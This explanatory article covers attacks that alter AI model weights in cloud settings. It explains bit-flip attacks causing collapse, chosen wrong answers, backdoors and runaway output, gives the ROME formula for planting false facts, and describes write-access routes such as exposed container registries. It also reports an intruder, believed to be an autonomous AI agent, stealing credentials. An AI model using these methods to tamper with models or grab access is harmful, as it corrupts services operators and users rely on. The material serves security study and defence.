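# Attacks that alter AI model weights, and their effects on cloud and data-centre infrastructure

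## What model weights are and where a cloud service keeps them

An AI model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what it outputs for any input. Weight tampering is the unauthorised alteration of these numbers. Someone who can rewrite them can change the model's behaviour without changing its program code or its users' questions. The subject draws on computer security, which covers who can write to a file or a memory chip, and on machine learning, which covers how a changed weight affects the output.

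Large models run in data centres. A cloud company typically keeps a model's files in one place and loads them onto many servers, so unrelated customers depend on the same weights. Operators also use AI to monitor, diagnose and repair their own computer systems, which the industry calls AIOps. An altered model in that role could affect machines well beyond the one it runs on.

### A neuron with two inputs

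A neural network is made up of a very large number of simple calculations. Each artificial neuron multiplies each input by a learned number called a weight, adds up the results, adds another learned number called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Imagine a neuron in a model that warns of overheating servers. Its first input is the temperature and its second is the speed of the cooling fans, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has produced a weight of 2.0 for temperature, a weight of −1.0 for fan speed and a bias of −0.6. A server with a temperature of 0.8 and fans at 0.5 gives:

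(2.0 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × 0.5) − 0.6 = 0.5

The total is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.5 and the warning goes out. Change the temperature weight to 1.0, and the same server gives:

(1.0 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.3

The rule turns −0.3 into zero, and nobody hears about the hot server.

A change like this is easy to miss. An engineer who tested the neuron only on a cool server and a very hot one would conclude that it worked. For a cool server (temperature 0.2, fans at 0.5), the neuron outputs zero with either weight. For a server at the top of the temperature scale with its fans stopped, it outputs 1.4 with the original weight and 0.4 with the altered one, so the warning goes out both times.

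Real models repeat this calculation on an enormous scale, and the output of one neuron becomes an input to others. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, counts biases among the weights, as does most everyday usage. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, describe the weights as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them. Kimi-K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has one trillion weights and takes up 554 GiB (about 595 gigabytes) of storage, even in a compact format that uses only four bits for most weights.

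### From the training run to GPU memory

During training, engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved file or set of files is called a checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that developers usually also log the model's error at each checkpoint on data kept out of training. At the end, the developer picks one checkpoint, tests it and approves it for release, and every later copy should match it.

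The approved model then gets an entry in a model registry, a catalogue that records its name, version and file location. The files go into a storage bucket, a container in a cloud company's storage service that other machines can access over the network. Changing the registry entry to point to different files has the same effect as replacing the files.

*Fast Model Weight Loading*, a guide from the chip company NVIDIA, describes two steps for loading a model's weights so that a server can run it. The server reads the weights from storage into its main memory, then they move into the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. The GPUs can read main memory directly, without the central processor's help. With cloud storage, the server often downloads the files to its own disk first. In the guide's worked example, Kimi-K2.7-Code starts as 87 files on shared storage and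 ends up spread over 16 GPUs in two servers, with about 37 GiB on each GPU. Together, those 16 pieces make one replica, or running copy, of the model.

A busy service runs many replicas. In the usual design each server receives and holds its own copy of the weights, according to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026). There are variations that matter for tampering:

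- A new replica can pull its weights from one that is already running, an option that NVIDIA documents. It then starts with whatever numbers the older replica holds, right or wrong.
- Several customised models can share a GPU. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) covers a system, FlashServe, that does this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a common base model. A change to the base would reach every model built on it.

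Servers reload weights fairly often. Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) lists four occasions: the addition of replicas during a traffic spike, restarts, the gradual roll-out of a new version, and the loss of a cheaply rented machine that the cloud company takes back. Reloading is slow, so operators avoid doing it needlessly. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights and around 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. The weights are supposed to stay the same between reloads, and *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a served checkpoint can remain unchanged across millions of requests.

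So the place where an attacker makes a change also determines when it starts to matter and how long it lasts. Access rules differ between companies, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Place | Who can normally write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Release engineers, the automated system that publishes models, registry administrators | At the next deployment that looks up the entry |
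| Storage bucket | Any person or program with write permission, storage administrators | When a replica next loads the files |
| A server's disk and main memory | The serving software, anyone with administrator rights on that server | When that server next loads from its own copy |
| GPU memory | The serving software, anyone who controls the server or its GPU driver | At once, until the next reload |

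During training, engineers and their training jobs can also write to the checkpoints. A malicious change at that stage can end up in the version the developer approves, so it differs from tampering with a model that has already been approved.

Permission policies determine who can write to registries and buckets. Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from the UK's environment department, describes the layers for one cloud service: policies attached to a person's role, policies attached to a particular model, limits that cover a whole organisation, and conditions such as the time or network address of a request. These policies name individual actions. A sample in AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* lists creating a model copy and checking its status as separate actions, so an administrator can grant either without the other.

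A model's developer may have no access to the copies in service. Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers, and AWS's *Data protection* explains that the Bedrock team owns the accounts from which each developer's models run. Bedrock copies the developer's software into those accounts after delivery, and the developer cannot enter them. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer and removes one group of people who might alter the deployed model. However, the developer, which knows the model best, cannot inspect the running copy and has to rely on AWS to keep it intact.

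### The parts of a cloud server

The host is the physical server together with its operating system and drivers. Cloud companies often divide one host among several customers, called tenants. A program called the hypervisor gives each tenant a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and is supposed to keep each tenant out of the others' memory. Some customers rent a whole host, which may then have no hypervisor and no other tenants.

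Programs send data and work to a GPU through software called the GPU driver. The driver sets up GPU memory and tracks which program may use which part, so it has considerable control over where weights are stored and what can access them.

Most servers also contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor and network connection and keeps working when the main computer, the host, is switched off. Operators use it to restart an unresponsive server or reinstall its software remotely. Although the BMC plays no part in running a model, whoever controls it can change what the host loads at startup, and most security software on the host cannot monitor the BMC.

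*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers by how much of this machinery they can reach. The weakest can only send requests to the model from outside. Others rent space on the same hardware as their target. Attackers with privileged software access control the operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware). This group includes the cloud company's own system administrators if the customer does not trust them. The strongest attackers have physical access to the machine.

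### How tampering differs from poisoning, injection and theft

Weight tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's weights after the developer has approved them. The attacker may overwrite one number or replace the whole file, either in storage or in memory. The term excludes the developer's own updates and anything that happened before approval.

Security specialists sort harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data stay authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that a system works when people need it. Tampering with weights is primarily a breach of integrity, but it also breaches availability if the altered model is too damaged to use.

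Data poisoning also produces bad weights, but the attacker does it through the training data. Anthropic researchers, whose work Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Comparing a model with the checkpoint its developer approved reveals tampering, which changes at least one bit, but not poisoning, because the approved checkpoint already contains the poisoned weights.

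In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. This does not change the weights, but it can be chained with an attack that does. Banerjee and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious prompt exploits a bug in a software library, causing repeated memory accesses that flip bits in nearby memory where weights are stored.

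Weight theft copies the numbers and leaves the originals as they were.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard US taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no category that neatly fits tampering with a model in service. The closest is "model poisoning", where the attacker controls the model's parameters, but the taxonomy treats this mainly as something that happens during training or in the supply chain. Its glossary includes Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, but describes it as a way to infer secrets.

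Banerjee and Aarne give direct edits to weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they expect developers to notice the edits. Setting many weights to zero is easy to spot, and adding random noise raises the model's error above the logged values. This seems right for crude damage during development, when there is a log to compare with. It is less convincing for a small edit aimed at one behaviour, or for a change in a server's memory that nobody checks. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about "model swap" attacks, in which someone trains a malicious model separately and replaces the real one with it. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints against these attacks.

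### Why protection against reading is not protection against writing

The best-known work on securing weights is RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and set out five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report covers "exclusively" the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and notes that integrity and availability also matter but fall outside its scope. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to the know-how behind models, again with the aim of keeping secrets from getting out. Banerjee and Aarne write that no equivalent framework exists for integrity, and they offer their own paper as a start.

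Many of RAND's recommendations would also hinder tampering. Limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people who could alter them. Requiring several people to approve a sensitive action would make tampering harder too, as would regularly comparing a system's configuration with a known good one.

Other measures restrict only outgoing data. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the size of large models makes theft easier to spot or prevent, and its fourth security level calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If that hardware limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying Kimi-K2.7-Code out would take nearly seven days. A command to overwrite one of the model's weights would fit in a single network packet, and the limit would not apply to it because it would be incoming traffic.

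Encryption also leaves weights open to tampering. It stops people without the key from reading a file, but someone who can write to the storage can still replace the encrypted file with an older version or corrupt part of it. With some encryption methods, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the matching bit of the decrypted data. Detecting these changes takes an extra check, such as verifying a digital signature, every time the weights load.

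Protecting weights from theft differs most from protecting them from alteration when anyone can download the model. Once a developer has published a model, according to RAND, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". That is true of theft, since the weights are no longer secret. But a hospital or data-centre operator that runs the published model still needs its own copy to be unaltered, and an attacker who wants to alter that copy can download the same weights and study them first.

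## How a small change in the weights alters what a model does

Most single changes to a model's weights have almost no effect. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping bits at random does not disrupt a large language model. But a few bits are so critical that flipping just one can leave a model unable to answer anything. Whether a bit is critical depends on how the computer stores each weight and where that weight sits in the network.

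### What a flipped bit does to a number

Floating-point formats store numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives a power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits that multiply that power. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its size, but flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two, which is enormous for the top exponent bit.

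Flipping one bit can change a weight from 2⁻⁶, or about 0.0156, to 1,024. FP16, a 16-bit format, stores a weight's exponent in five bits and adds 15 to it first, so that the stored number is never negative. An exponent of −6 is therefore stored as 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11001, which is 25. Subtracting 15 gives an exponent of 10, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. BF16 also uses 16 bits but gives eight of them to the exponent, and flipping the first exponent bit of the same weight produces a number with 37 digits.

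Many operators shrink their models through quantisation, which stores weights as small whole numbers. In INT8, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor that many weights share. The first bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123. With a scale factor of 0.001, the weight would go from 0.005 to −0.123. That is a large change, but the INT8 range limits it, whereas flipping one bit of a floating-point weight can make it far larger.

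| Format | Bits before the flip | Bits after the flip | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Exponent 01001 | Exponent 11001 | 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) | 2¹⁰ (1,024) |
| BF16 | Exponent 01111001 | Exponent 11111001 | 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) | 2¹²² (about 5 × 10³⁶) |
| INT8 | 00000101 | 10000101 | 5 | −123 |

The position of the flipped bit matters as much as the format. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.75 in FP32, the 32-bit format, as an example. A single flip can turn it into −0.75, 0.875, 1.5 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit.

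A smaller change to a weight is sometimes more useful to an attacker than the largest possible one. If a floating-point weight has a size between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit produces infinity or the special value "not a number". Very large weights can produce the same values later in the calculation. The program may then stop with an error, which alerts the operator.

Quantisation makes a model more resistant to random bit flips, but it leaves some weights vulnerable. Software for running quantised models usually keeps a small share of the weights in a wider format, because rounding them would hurt accuracy. In image models these are the biases, and in language models they include the weights that rescale signals between layers. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single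 random bits in ResNet18, an image classifier. Flips in the wide-format weights reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for flips in the quantised (INT8) weights. The INT8 weights hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the image models they tested, so a random error nearly always does little harm, but an attacker can target the wide-format weights.

### How researchers find the sensitive bits

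A model with billions of weights has too many bits to test one by one, so attackers first estimate the effect of changing them. To do this they need a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly. Developers use gradients to reduce the loss during training, but an attacker with a copy of the model can use them to increase it.

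Multiplying a weight's gradient by the size of the change gives a rough estimate of the effect on the loss. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 0.3 and a bit flip would change its value by 1.0, while weight B has a gradient of 2.0 but a bit flip would change its value by only 0.01. The estimated effect is 0.3 for A and 0.02 for B, so A is the better target even though the loss is more sensitive to B.

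These forecasts are reliable only for small changes to a weight, and flipping a bit can change a weight by a very large amount. The attacker therefore flips the most promising candidates in a copy of the model and measures the effect.

Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues built a systematic search on this idea in 2019, in an attack on image classifiers known as the Bit-Flip Attack. Almalky and colleagues, who include Rakin, describe three steps:

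1. Within each layer, find the weights with the largest gradients, simulate flips in them and keep the flip with the greatest effect.
2. Compare the best flips from all the layers and choose the winner.
3. Make that flip permanent in the copy, then repeat the first two steps until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

The search must be repeated because each flip changes the gradients of the other weights. It produces a short list of bits, which the attacker still has to flip in the real model, for instance with Rowhammer.

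Language models made this search much more expensive. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, short for Sneaky Bit-Flip Attack, cut the cost and added a rule for stealth: the altered weight must stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. A check for freak values would then miss it. Their score for each weight is:

score = |gradient| × largest change that one permitted flip can make

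The paper's example is a weight of 0.5, stored in FP16, in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which breaks the rule. Flipping the last mantissa bit gives 0.500488, which hardly matters. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1.0. This is the largest change allowed under the rule, so it is the one used in the score.

The program saves work because no permitted flip can change a weight by more than the difference between the layer's smallest and largest weights. It goes through each layer's weights in order of gradient, largest first, and keeps a list of the 100 best scores so far. When it reaches a weight whose score could not make the list even with the largest possible change, it skips the rest of the layer. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model, this reduced the number of scores to calculate from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

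### Collapse

The easiest effect to produce is collapse, in which the model stops being useful for anything. Guo and colleagues tested SBFA on seven language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. Before the attack, the BF16 versions scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Flipping one bit in each model reduced its score to zero. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

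In each BF16 model, the search found between 8 and 53 bits that could individually push the MMLU score below chance.

Storing weights as INT8 made the attack slightly harder. When the search could target only INT8 weights, a single bit flip succeeded in 11 of 14 tests (the seven models on two benchmarks), and the other three tests took between three and seven flips. When the search could also target the weights left in floating point, one flip was enough in every test, which fits the gap that Abumandour and colleagues measured.

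The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because each is the best of three runs on 100 questions, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain a fall from 70% to zero. The attacker in these tests has the full weights and 200 sample questions for calculating gradients.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, looked for single bits that change a model's behaviour when flipped. They tested DeepSeek and Qwen models saved as GGUF, a format that packs a whole language model into one file, and selected 15 bits, five for each of three effects. Flips in the first group produced factual or logical errors in 85.6% of samples, flips in the second weakened knowledge and reasoning in 78.3%, and flips in the third produced harmful text in 91.2%. In one demonstration, a model with one flipped bit answered an ordinary question by calling for the extermination of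 humans.

The accuracy figures suggest that these flips give an attacker only crude control over a model's behaviour. Models with flips from the harmful-text group averaged 5.2% accuracy, against 57.3% for models with randomly chosen flips. Users would quickly notice that something was wrong with a model that inaccurate.

The attack also requires more access than the paper's abstract suggests. The attacker first needs the weight file, to find which bit to flip, and then has to run a program on the victim's machine. The abstract describes an attack over ordinary network connections that flips a bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cuts the model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero.

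Almalky and colleagues tried to attack a model without knowing its weights. Their attacker knows only the model's architecture (its layout of layers and connections) and studies a public model with the same architecture. The method uses no gradients. It finds the layer that most changes the spread of the signals passing through it, looks in that layer for large weights that receive large inputs, and tests flipping the top bit in the leading candidates. They estimate that this takes about 34 GB of memory for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, half as much as a gradient search needs.

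The attacks targeted six models with 7 billion to 13 billion weights. INT8 versions collapsed after at most 16 bit flips. Four models with 4-bit weights collapsed after 1 to 24 flips. A single flip reduced Llama 2-7B's MMLU score from 39.5% to 23.5%, while 24 flips reduced Mistral-7B's from 56.9% to 22.9%.

The search found the same positions when run on encyclopedia text and on science questions, so the attacker does not need the victim's data. There is less evidence on whether the attacker needs the victim's weights, because the experiments attacked the same public models that the search used. The results make it plausible that the positions would carry over to a privately customised version of such a model, which starts from the same weights, but they do not show that the positions would carry over to a model trained separately.

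### Chosen wrong answers

It is harder to make a model give one particular wrong answer while it otherwise keeps working. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) chose two questions, asking for the first US president and the world's highest mountain. They replaced the ordinary loss with one that falls as the attacker's chosen words become more likely in the answer. They also tested the 100 best flips on unrelated material and penalised any that made the model perform worse on it. Their main experiments searched only the final layer, which turns the model's internal result into scores for possible next words.

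The attack worked on all three models, in both INT8 and BF16. Qwen3-8B needed 3 or 4 bit flips to give the false answers William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed 7 flips and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 13 or 14, with John Adams as the false president.

Planting a plausible falsehood took far fewer bit flips than planting an absurd one. On Qwen3-8B, planting Harrison alone took one flip, because his first name was already among the model's 20 most likely next words at that point. Planting "Sakiko", a Japanese name with no connection to the question, took eight. Planting "Sakiko" together with an invented "Mount Anon" took 32 and did more damage to the model's performance on other tasks. The model then scored 60% on school maths problems, compared with 81% after the plausible edits, and 32% on trivia, compared with 48%.

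Restricting the search also mattered. When Guo and colleagues searched every layer of the Llama model, four flips were enough to plant the answers, but the maths score fell to zero. The test covered only two trivia questions, and the attacker again had the full weights. The Qwen result is still much more worrying than collapse, because an operator who ran a few general checks on the altered model could easily miss the problem.

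Almalky and colleagues carried out a cruder version without access to the victim's weights, pushing three INT8 models towards option C in a multiple-choice test. Two bit flips raised the share of questions on which Llama 2-7B chose C from about 25% to 100%. The other two models reached about 90% with four and ten flips. The attacker also needs the test questions.

Flips can also weaken a model's refusals, so that it carries out requests its developer trained it to turn down.

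An attacker who flips bits has to accept whatever new values the flips produce. Someone who can overwrite weights freely, in a file or through the server that runs the model, can calculate the values they want. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, gives a formula for this. They developed it to study and correct the facts a language model has learned, but it can equally well plant a false one. It treats one layer as a lookup table that turns a key, which stands for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value, which carries information about that subject:

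W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the layer's weight matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k is the key, the column of numbers that enters the layer when the model processes the subject.
- v is the value that the editor wants the layer to produce for that key.
- Wk is what the layer produces now, so v − Wk is the correction it needs.
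- C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. To calculate it, the editor multiplies each key in a large sample by its own transpose and averages the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.
- ᵀ marks the transpose, which turns a column into a row.

The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The denominator is a single number, because it is a row times a column, so it only sets the size of the change.

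To illustrate the formula with two inputs and two outputs, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), written as rows to save space.

1. The layer currently produces Wk = (1, 0), so the correction v − Wk is (−1, 1).
2. C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the bottom of the fraction is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.
3. The correction as a column, times (1, 0) as a row, gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
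4. Adding this to the identity matrix gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as the editor wanted, and still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1). However, the edit also changes the output for any input that overlaps with the key. For example, (1, 1) used to come out as (1, 1) and now comes out as (0, 2). Keys in real models routinely overlap, so the edit includes C to disturb the outputs for keys common in ordinary text as little as possible.

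In a rank-one edit, every row of the change to the weight matrix is a multiple of the same row. The edit can alter every number in a large matrix, many of them only slightly, so it suits an attacker with write access and could hardly be reproduced by flipping a few bits.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's trigger. Li and colleagues showed with the OneFlip attack that flipping a single bit can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Earlier methods that planted backdoors in running models needed roughly ten to a hundred bit flips.

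OneFlip targets a weight in the final layer, where each weight links a neuron to one label. The attacker looks for a weight that flipping one bit would raise to between 1 and 2, well above the neuron's weights for the other labels. In the paper's example, the weight goes from 0.75 to 1.5. For an ordinary image the neuron outputs only 0.1, so its contribution to the label rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which is too little to matter. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that raises the neuron's output to 10. When the pattern is added to an image, the contribution is 10 × 1.5 = 15, and the model chooses the attacker's label.

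One bit flip is enough because Li and colleagues choose the bit first and then fit the trigger to it. Earlier attacks usually fixed the trigger first and then searched for bits that would respond to it.

The tests covered four classifiers, including one for German traffic signs and a vision transformer, a newer design that borrows its structure from language models. On average, the classifiers assigned the attacker's label to 99.6% of images with the trigger. Their accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, which is too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

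All four were image classifiers with FP32 weights. Large language models rarely run in that format because it uses too much memory. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip backdoor for quantised models, so smaller number formats do not guarantee safety. Neither attack shows that one flip could plant a reliable backdoor in a large language model.

### Endless or costly output

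Some tampering leaves the answers roughly intact but makes them more expensive. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. If tampering prevents the model from producing the marker, it keeps writing until it reaches a limit the operator has set. Customers often pay by the token, so the extra text can increase their bills.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) targets mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. Each layer contains several smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Lin and colleagues found that certain experts are active mainly when the model is about to stop generating text. They flipped three bits per expert in the router so that it picked those experts less often.

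The results varied a lot between models:

- Mixtral gave the clearest success. With flips aimed at 37 experts, or 111 flips in all, its answers on a news-classification task became about 26 times as long. Accuracy slipped only from 84% to 80%. Flips aimed at just two experts roughly tripled the length.
- Phi-3.5's answers grew by between 21% and 526%, depending on the task and on how many experts the flips targeted.
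- GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote between 9% and 556% more.
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite wrote far more but fell apart. Under the broader attack, its accuracy dropped from 81% to 16% on news classification and from 92% to zero on judging film reviews. That is collapse with a large bill attached.

Lin and colleagues got the paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, by switching experts off directly in software, not by flipping bits. They also stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and the "infinite" loops in their title are answers that reached this limit. They assume an attacker who knows all the weights, and they did not carry out the flips on real hardware.

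An attack that slows a model down may leave its answers unchanged, so operators also have to monitor timing or repetition, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of such attacks by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026). They add that the same slowdown can be harmless in a system with spare capacity and strict limits but serious in one without them.

### What the attacker has to know and control

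Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows every weight. An attacker can easily get the weights of a published model, but would first have to steal those of a model that its developer keeps secret, so security against theft gives some protection against precise tampering.

The OneFlip paper concludes that "the practical risk remains low", according to SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, because many companies keep their models confidential and the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the model. Qiang Zeng, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that an attacker with moderate resources poses a high risk, since companies release many models openly and cloud customers share hardware. These statements are compatible if the first is about models in general and the second about open models on shared machines. The attack also requires memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer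 and a way to feed the model inputs that contain the trigger, according to the project's website, George Mason University's *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025).

Some researchers, including Almalky and colleagues, have studied attackers who know less. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, examines how to plant backdoors with only partial knowledge of the model.

In real memory, an attacker can flip only certain bits, contrary to the other common assumption that they can flip any bit. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) criticised earlier work for making this assumption and demonstrated a backdoor attack on actual hardware. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the problem persists even when an attack needs only one bit. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from chip to chip, and an attempt to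 flip one bit often flips others nearby. Those extra flips can ruin the backdoor or the whole model.

Roy and colleagues start from the bit flips that a particular chip allows. Their program works out how to line up the model's weights with the chip's weak cells so that all the resulting flips, including the unwanted ones, together create a backdoor. On three ordinary memory chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The models were small classifiers that sort images into ten categories, and the attacker still needs their weights. The trigger's success rate is probably a fairer estimate than OneFlip's 99.6% of what a backdoor attack achieves when the hardware determines which bits flip.

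| Attack | What the attacker knows | Which bits have to flip | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA, by Guo and colleagues | All the weights | Usually one exact bit | Collapse |
| GGUF study, by Yan and colleagues | All the weights | One exact bit | Errors, harmful text or collapse |
| TFL, by Guo and colleagues | All the weights | 1 to 36 exact bits | Chosen wrong answers |
| OneFlip, by Li and colleagues | All the weights | One exact bit | Backdoor |
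| Groundhog, by Lin and colleagues | All the weights | Three exact bits per expert | Long, costly output |
| ROBBIN, by Roy and colleagues | All the weights | A combination that the chip allows | Backdoor |
| Invisible Hands, by Almalky and colleagues | The architecture, plus a public model that shares it | 1 to 24 exact bits | Collapse, or a fixed choice of answer |
| CoarseHammer, by Abumandour and colleagues | The architecture | Any bits in certain small groups of weights | Collapse |

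CoarseHammer, from November 2026, drops the assumptions that the attacker knows the weights' current values and can hit an exact bit. It targets the weights that quantised models keep in wide formats, where almost any bit flip does damage. Abumandour and colleagues tried it on six image and audio classifiers and four language models with between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion weights. When they could place flips freely within the target groups, between 81.5% and 100% of runs reduced the model to guessing, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

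CoarseHammer's advantage was greatest on memory with very few weak cells. In simulations with one flippable bit in every hundred million, it succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three older attacks that depend on flipping specific bits never succeeded. It also worked when Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six classifiers during the attack. Four of them still ended up doing no better than guessing in every run, and the other two, which had started above 94% accuracy, fell to averages of 16% and 25%.

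The researchers then ran CoarseHammer on a real server, without access to the model file, and brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. The attacker still has to discover the model's architecture and run a program on the same machine. CoarseHammer can break a model, which a customer might notice within minutes, but it cannot choose a wrong answer or plant a backdoor. Those subtler effects still require knowing the weights and controlling much more closely which bits flip.

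## Altering model files in storage and distribution

An attacker who can write to a stored checkpoint escapes the limits of bit flipping, and the change survives a restart.

Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a set of blog posts from 2020, describes such an attack on a small model that judges whether a photo shows a husky. Changing a single number, the bias of the last neuron, raised the model's score for a picture without a husky from under 0.1% to 86%, but it also pushed every other picture towards "husky". Training the model a little further made it answer "husky" when a picture had a purple dot in the corner. However, accuracy on test pictures fell from the mid-80s to 71%, which anyone who reran the tests would notice. After the altered file replaced the one in use, the web server had to restart before the new weights took effect.

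### How attackers get write access

All but the last step of that attack can happen on the attacker's own computer. The last step requires write access to the real file, and the simplest way to get it is to log in with someone else's credentials. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, describes an intruder that found a storage system still using its factory-set username and password. The intruder, which Clark believes was an AI agent working without human help, listed storage buckets that included machine-learning files. Clark reports only that it read files and took credentials, but that login normally carries full administrator rights, so the intruder could probably have overwritten the models as well.

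Sometimes the permissions themselves are too broad. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws, since fixed, in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. To adapt a model, a customer submits a tuning job, which Google runs under a special service account. That account could create, read, overwrite and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. Anyone with permission to submit a tuning job could include their own code in it and use the account's permissions. The researchers used this access to explore the system and export data, but did not alter any checkpoints.

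Tuning jobs, format converters and quantisation tools all read a checkpoint and write a new one, so a compromised tool can change the weights during its normal work. Conversion also makes the change harder to find. Quantising a model rewrites nearly all of the file, so the operator cannot compare it directly with the developer's original. They would have to repeat the conversion with trusted tools and compare the results.

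Insiders such as release engineers already have write access, so they do not need to break in. Embrace The Red adds that the person who changed a file may deny it. Without a log of who wrote to the file and when, the operator cannot tell whether the denial is true.

### Exposed container registries

Operators often package a model with the software that runs it in a container image. They store these images in a container registry, from which servers download them. If anyone can write to the registry, an attacker can alter the models in its images.

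In *Silent Sabotage*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet for registries meant to be private and found 8,817 that required no login. Based on the servers' responses, 6,259 of these (71%) appeared to let strangers upload images as well as download them. Oliveira and Fiser didn't test this by uploading anything, but an independent researcher who uploaded harmless images succeeded with 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), so the inference looks sound.

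The two researchers then examined the contents of 3,579 registries and found 480 AI-related images. Their 2023 study had found none, but it covered only registries hosted by cloud companies. The images contained 1,453 different models. Some belonged to firms that sell facial recognition and traffic-offence detection systems to cities.

Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between different machine-learning programs. An ONNX file has four main parts:

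- a description of the model, with its name and version
- the graph, which lists the network's layers and how they connect
- the weights and biases
- the kinds of input the model accepts and output it produces

ONNX stores a model's weights and computation graph in protobuf, a general-purpose format for exchanging data. The weights are unencrypted, and the file has no built-in signature for checking that it matches what the developer released. Anyone with the file can open it in ordinary software, change the weights and save it. They can also edit the graph without changing the weights, for example by adding a layer that responds to a trigger or by changing how the model scales its inputs.

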